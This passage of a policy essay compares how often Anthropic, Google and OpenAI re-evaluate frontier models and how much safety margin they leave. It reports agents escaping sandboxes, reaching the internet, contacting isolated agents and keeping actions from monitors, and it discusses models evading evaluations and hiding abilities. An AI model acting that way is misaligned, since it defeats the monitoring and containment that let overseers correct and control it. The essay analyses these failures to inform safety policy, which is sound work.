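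A longer interval between evaluations can leave more time to improve the tests. Some of those tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, and a weak test can badly understate what an agent can do. But a longer interval also needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic lengthened the interval while no longer giving a number for the buffer.

### What the current policies require

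Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, their safeguards and the remaining risk. Each report covers the models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in a report may therefore be seven months old by the time the next one comes out.

Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

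Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests a new frontier model against a list of critical capability levels before the model's first external deployment, except in low-risk cases such as deployment to a small group of trusted testers. After each later round of post-training, Google checks whether the model's capabilities have materially changed. It repeats the full assessment only if the change could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

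Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that it should have warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds. Google DeepMind also planned for the gap between rounds of testing in the framework's first version. This is the right way to think about the time between tests, but Google doesn't say how large a buffer the thresholds leave.

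If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may update the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether Google changed it for that reason or because the alert was inconvenient.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. (OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law.) OpenAI evaluates models before deployment, and every six months it decides whether to update its published report on the most capable ones. It won't consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

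- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code of Practice.

So the six-month rule requires a decision about a report, not a new round of tests. OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. It promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure, although it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. It also treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, because better scaffolds may reveal more ability.

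| Developer | When it assesses a model again | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable or riskier model | No number |
| Google | When a new version has materially changed | Alert thresholds, with no number for the buffer |
| OpenAI | When the risk may have changed, plus a decision every 6 months on updating its report | "Appropriate", with no number |

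### Waiting for signs of change

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover written commitments, not what the companies do. Anthropic and Google have both revised their policies since.

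Stelling and colleagues argue that, because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, thresholds need safety margins and companies should choose their safeguards in advance. This is a strong objection to testing only after someone notices a jump in capability, since the agent may have had the ability for weeks by then.

The developer may also be checking the wrong measures. Google uses characteristics such as a model's size and its scores on general benchmarks to decide whether the model has materially changed. Those measures might not reveal that a model had improved only at hiding flaws from its reviewer, just as the Epoch index gave little sign of GPT-6 Astra's gain in silent reasoning.

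OpenAI comes closest to testing for the ability that matters here. Its risk tiers for loss of control include one in which a model can reliably evade many kinds of evaluation and insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. In the next tier up, monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

They are also hard to apply, because a model that can reliably evade evaluations may be able to hide this ability. A developer needs to detect the ability while it is still developing, which requires setting a margin below the threshold and testing often enough to catch the model within that margin.

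### Models in use before release

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, and that model may write the code and run the experiments that produce the next one. An evaluation schedule based on releases can miss this period entirely.

At Anthropic, the 30-day limit starts when the company determines that an internal model is riskier than those it has analysed, not when staff begin to use it, so a slow determination lengthens the gap without breaking the rule. However, Anthropic's Risk Reports always cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Once a model reaches the relevant level, Google applies its misalignment rules to high-risk internal deployment but not to further development. OpenAI covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent oversight.

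Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) relays AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### How much can change in six months

The trend in METR's time horizons gives a rough idea of how much capabilities can grow between evaluations. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and several later estimates are close to four months. The average since 2019 is about 207 days.

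| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 6 months plus 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.0× | 4.1× | 5.2× |
| Four months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 3.4× |
| 207 days | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.0× |

The last column applies to someone relying on an old Risk Report that described the company 30 days before publication.

These figures measure how much agents improve, not how far an overseer falls behind. Suppose a reviewer can reliably judge work that takes a person up to 24 hours, and the agent's horizon is 8 hours. After six months, the horizon would be about 33 hours at the fastest rate, 23 at the middle one and 15 at the slowest. A reviewer whose ability stayed the same would have fallen behind only at the fastest rate. The agent's horizon would reach 24 hours after 141 days at the fastest rate, 193 at the middle one and 328 at the slowest.

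If the developer rebuilt the reviewer halfway through and doubled its horizon to 48 hours, the reviewer would still be ahead at all three rates. But an agent that started with a 20-hour horizon would overtake the unchanged reviewer within two months, even at the slowest rate.

The trend also compares successive models from across the industry. Much of the growth comes from new releases, which usually get their own tests, so a fourfold rise between two scheduled checks doesn't require any single model to improve fourfold. Testing at fixed intervals matters most for changes that release tests miss, such as further training, new scaffolds and accumulated memories, and for models that stay inside the company. Nobody publishes a comparable trend for how quickly overseers improve, so developers can't use these multiples to work out a safe interval between tests.

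### When the test can no longer measure the agent

A developer can also run a test on time and still learn too little from it. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. One extra success on those five tasks raises the score on them by 20 percentage points. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would, by luck alone, solve at least four or at most one of them 38% of the time.

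An agent with a measured time horizon of 12 hours today would pass 16 hours, the limit of what METR can measure well, in 37 days if its horizon doubles every 89 days, 51 days if it doubles every four months, and 86 days if it doubles every 207 days. In all three cases, the agent would pass that limit before the next six-monthly test. A developer who tested every month would find out sooner that the agent had reached the limit, but wouldn't know how far above it the agent had gone.

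Longer tests exist, such as *EdgeBench*, although it measures how far an agent gets, not the length of task it can complete. These tests take longer to build and run, so they are harder to fit into a short interval.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said this was becoming harder to establish confidently and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It therefore wrote a separate report on the model's sabotage risk, and promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This shifts the question from what the model can do to whether people would catch it misbehaving, which depends on the overseer as well as the agent.

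### OpenAI's pauses

If an overseer can't be ready in time, the developer can hold the agent back, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

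The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

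The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before the repairs, the agents could escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That offers some reassurance about easy escapes, but less about difficult ones, which a more capable agent would be better at finding.

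At the 89-day doubling rate, a time horizon grows by about 9% in eleven days, so the delay itself gained OpenAI very little. The pause was useful because OpenAI repaired its defences during it with the help of agents, much as proponents of amplification would recommend. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models internally, so they couldn't gain ability within a run, as they still could have if it had paused only training.

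On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, so even a highly capable overseer could not have judged those actions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

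Both pauses followed incidents rather than scheduled tests. OpenAI learned that its safeguards were inadequate when an agent got past them, as with the Hugging Face attack in July. A lag in evaluation is tolerable only if the resulting incidents are small enough for the company to recover from.

OpenAI has also called for developers to make a safety case before frontier training runs continue. The decision would then come before the agent improves. But the case would have to cover versions of the agent that don't exist yet, so it would need either a buffer or a rule for when to stop the run and test again.

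### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
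- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless or secretive rival. Suppose Anthropic and a rival each expect to have such a model within two months, and the rival publishes almost nothing about its safeguards. Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead or strong evidence that the rival was being careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but that is a statement of intent.

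Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be right about the risk to the world as a whole, but it doesn't make Anthropic's overseer better at judging an agent that has become more capable than it.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

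Embedded evaluators could shorten the interval, especially for outsiders, because they might examine checkpoints, internal models and the monitoring system. The METR and Redwood review is an example of what evaluators can find with such access.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

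In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. The earlier risk assessments would close much of the gap in today's release-based schedules.

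The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will initially wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves the capabilities of future models. Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for this speed limit.

The pledge's wording still allowed Anthropic to use the new model for safety research during the wait. If Anthropic used those two weeks to build better reviewers from the new model, the overseer could get a head start. Two weeks is enough for experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, but leaves little time to study failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days.

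Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

Anthropic's models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 came out about 60 days apart on average. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait would slow the pace by about 19%, a 60-day wait by half and a 90-day wait by 60%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people would continue the research with older models during the wait.

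Anthropic has taken a larger step with its next model by delaying the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety and security weren't good enough by then. According to The Straits Times, no incident prompted the delay, and moving staff to security work helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The delay is closer to what the inequality requires than either of OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic stopped before the agent had caused a problem.

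The rate of improvement may also be changing. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An evaluation interval based on the slower rate should now be about half as long. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for automated research. Since July, Anthropic has made clear that the threshold requires progress to be faster than past rates, not just much faster than it would be without AI.

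Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy that month. It doesn't establish that the company changed how often it tests its models.

### The case against slowing

Competition is the main argument against slowing down. A company that waits may lose customers and influence to one that doesn't, and the rival might then oversee its agents less well. Amodei uses a version of this argument against a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

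Others oppose even a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry didn't need one, noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His administration did support some outside scrutiny, and he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and external auditors.

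Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay without an agreement. This works if the company notices the problem itself and is willing to accept the drawbacks of waiting. It would be less likely to notice the problem if its overseer lagged badly, and less willing to wait if the race were close.

The argument about China depends on how large the American lead is. Mowshowitz thinks that the lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If the answer is no, competition isn't Amodei's only reason for continuing.

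Some critics want to go much further than pacing. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the right response is to stop the car. Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law banning AI too powerful for people to control. Under a ban, developers wouldn't have to work out how quickly an overseer must improve to stay ahead of the AI it oversees, but somebody would still have to recognise a banned system before a company finished building it.

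A law that applied to every developer would partly answer the competition argument, because careful companies would no longer be the only ones waiting. But Mowshowitz worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without doing the work properly. A rule that set only how often companies must test would have the same weakness, because a company could meet every monthly deadline by testing its agent with a small token budget and a poor scaffold.
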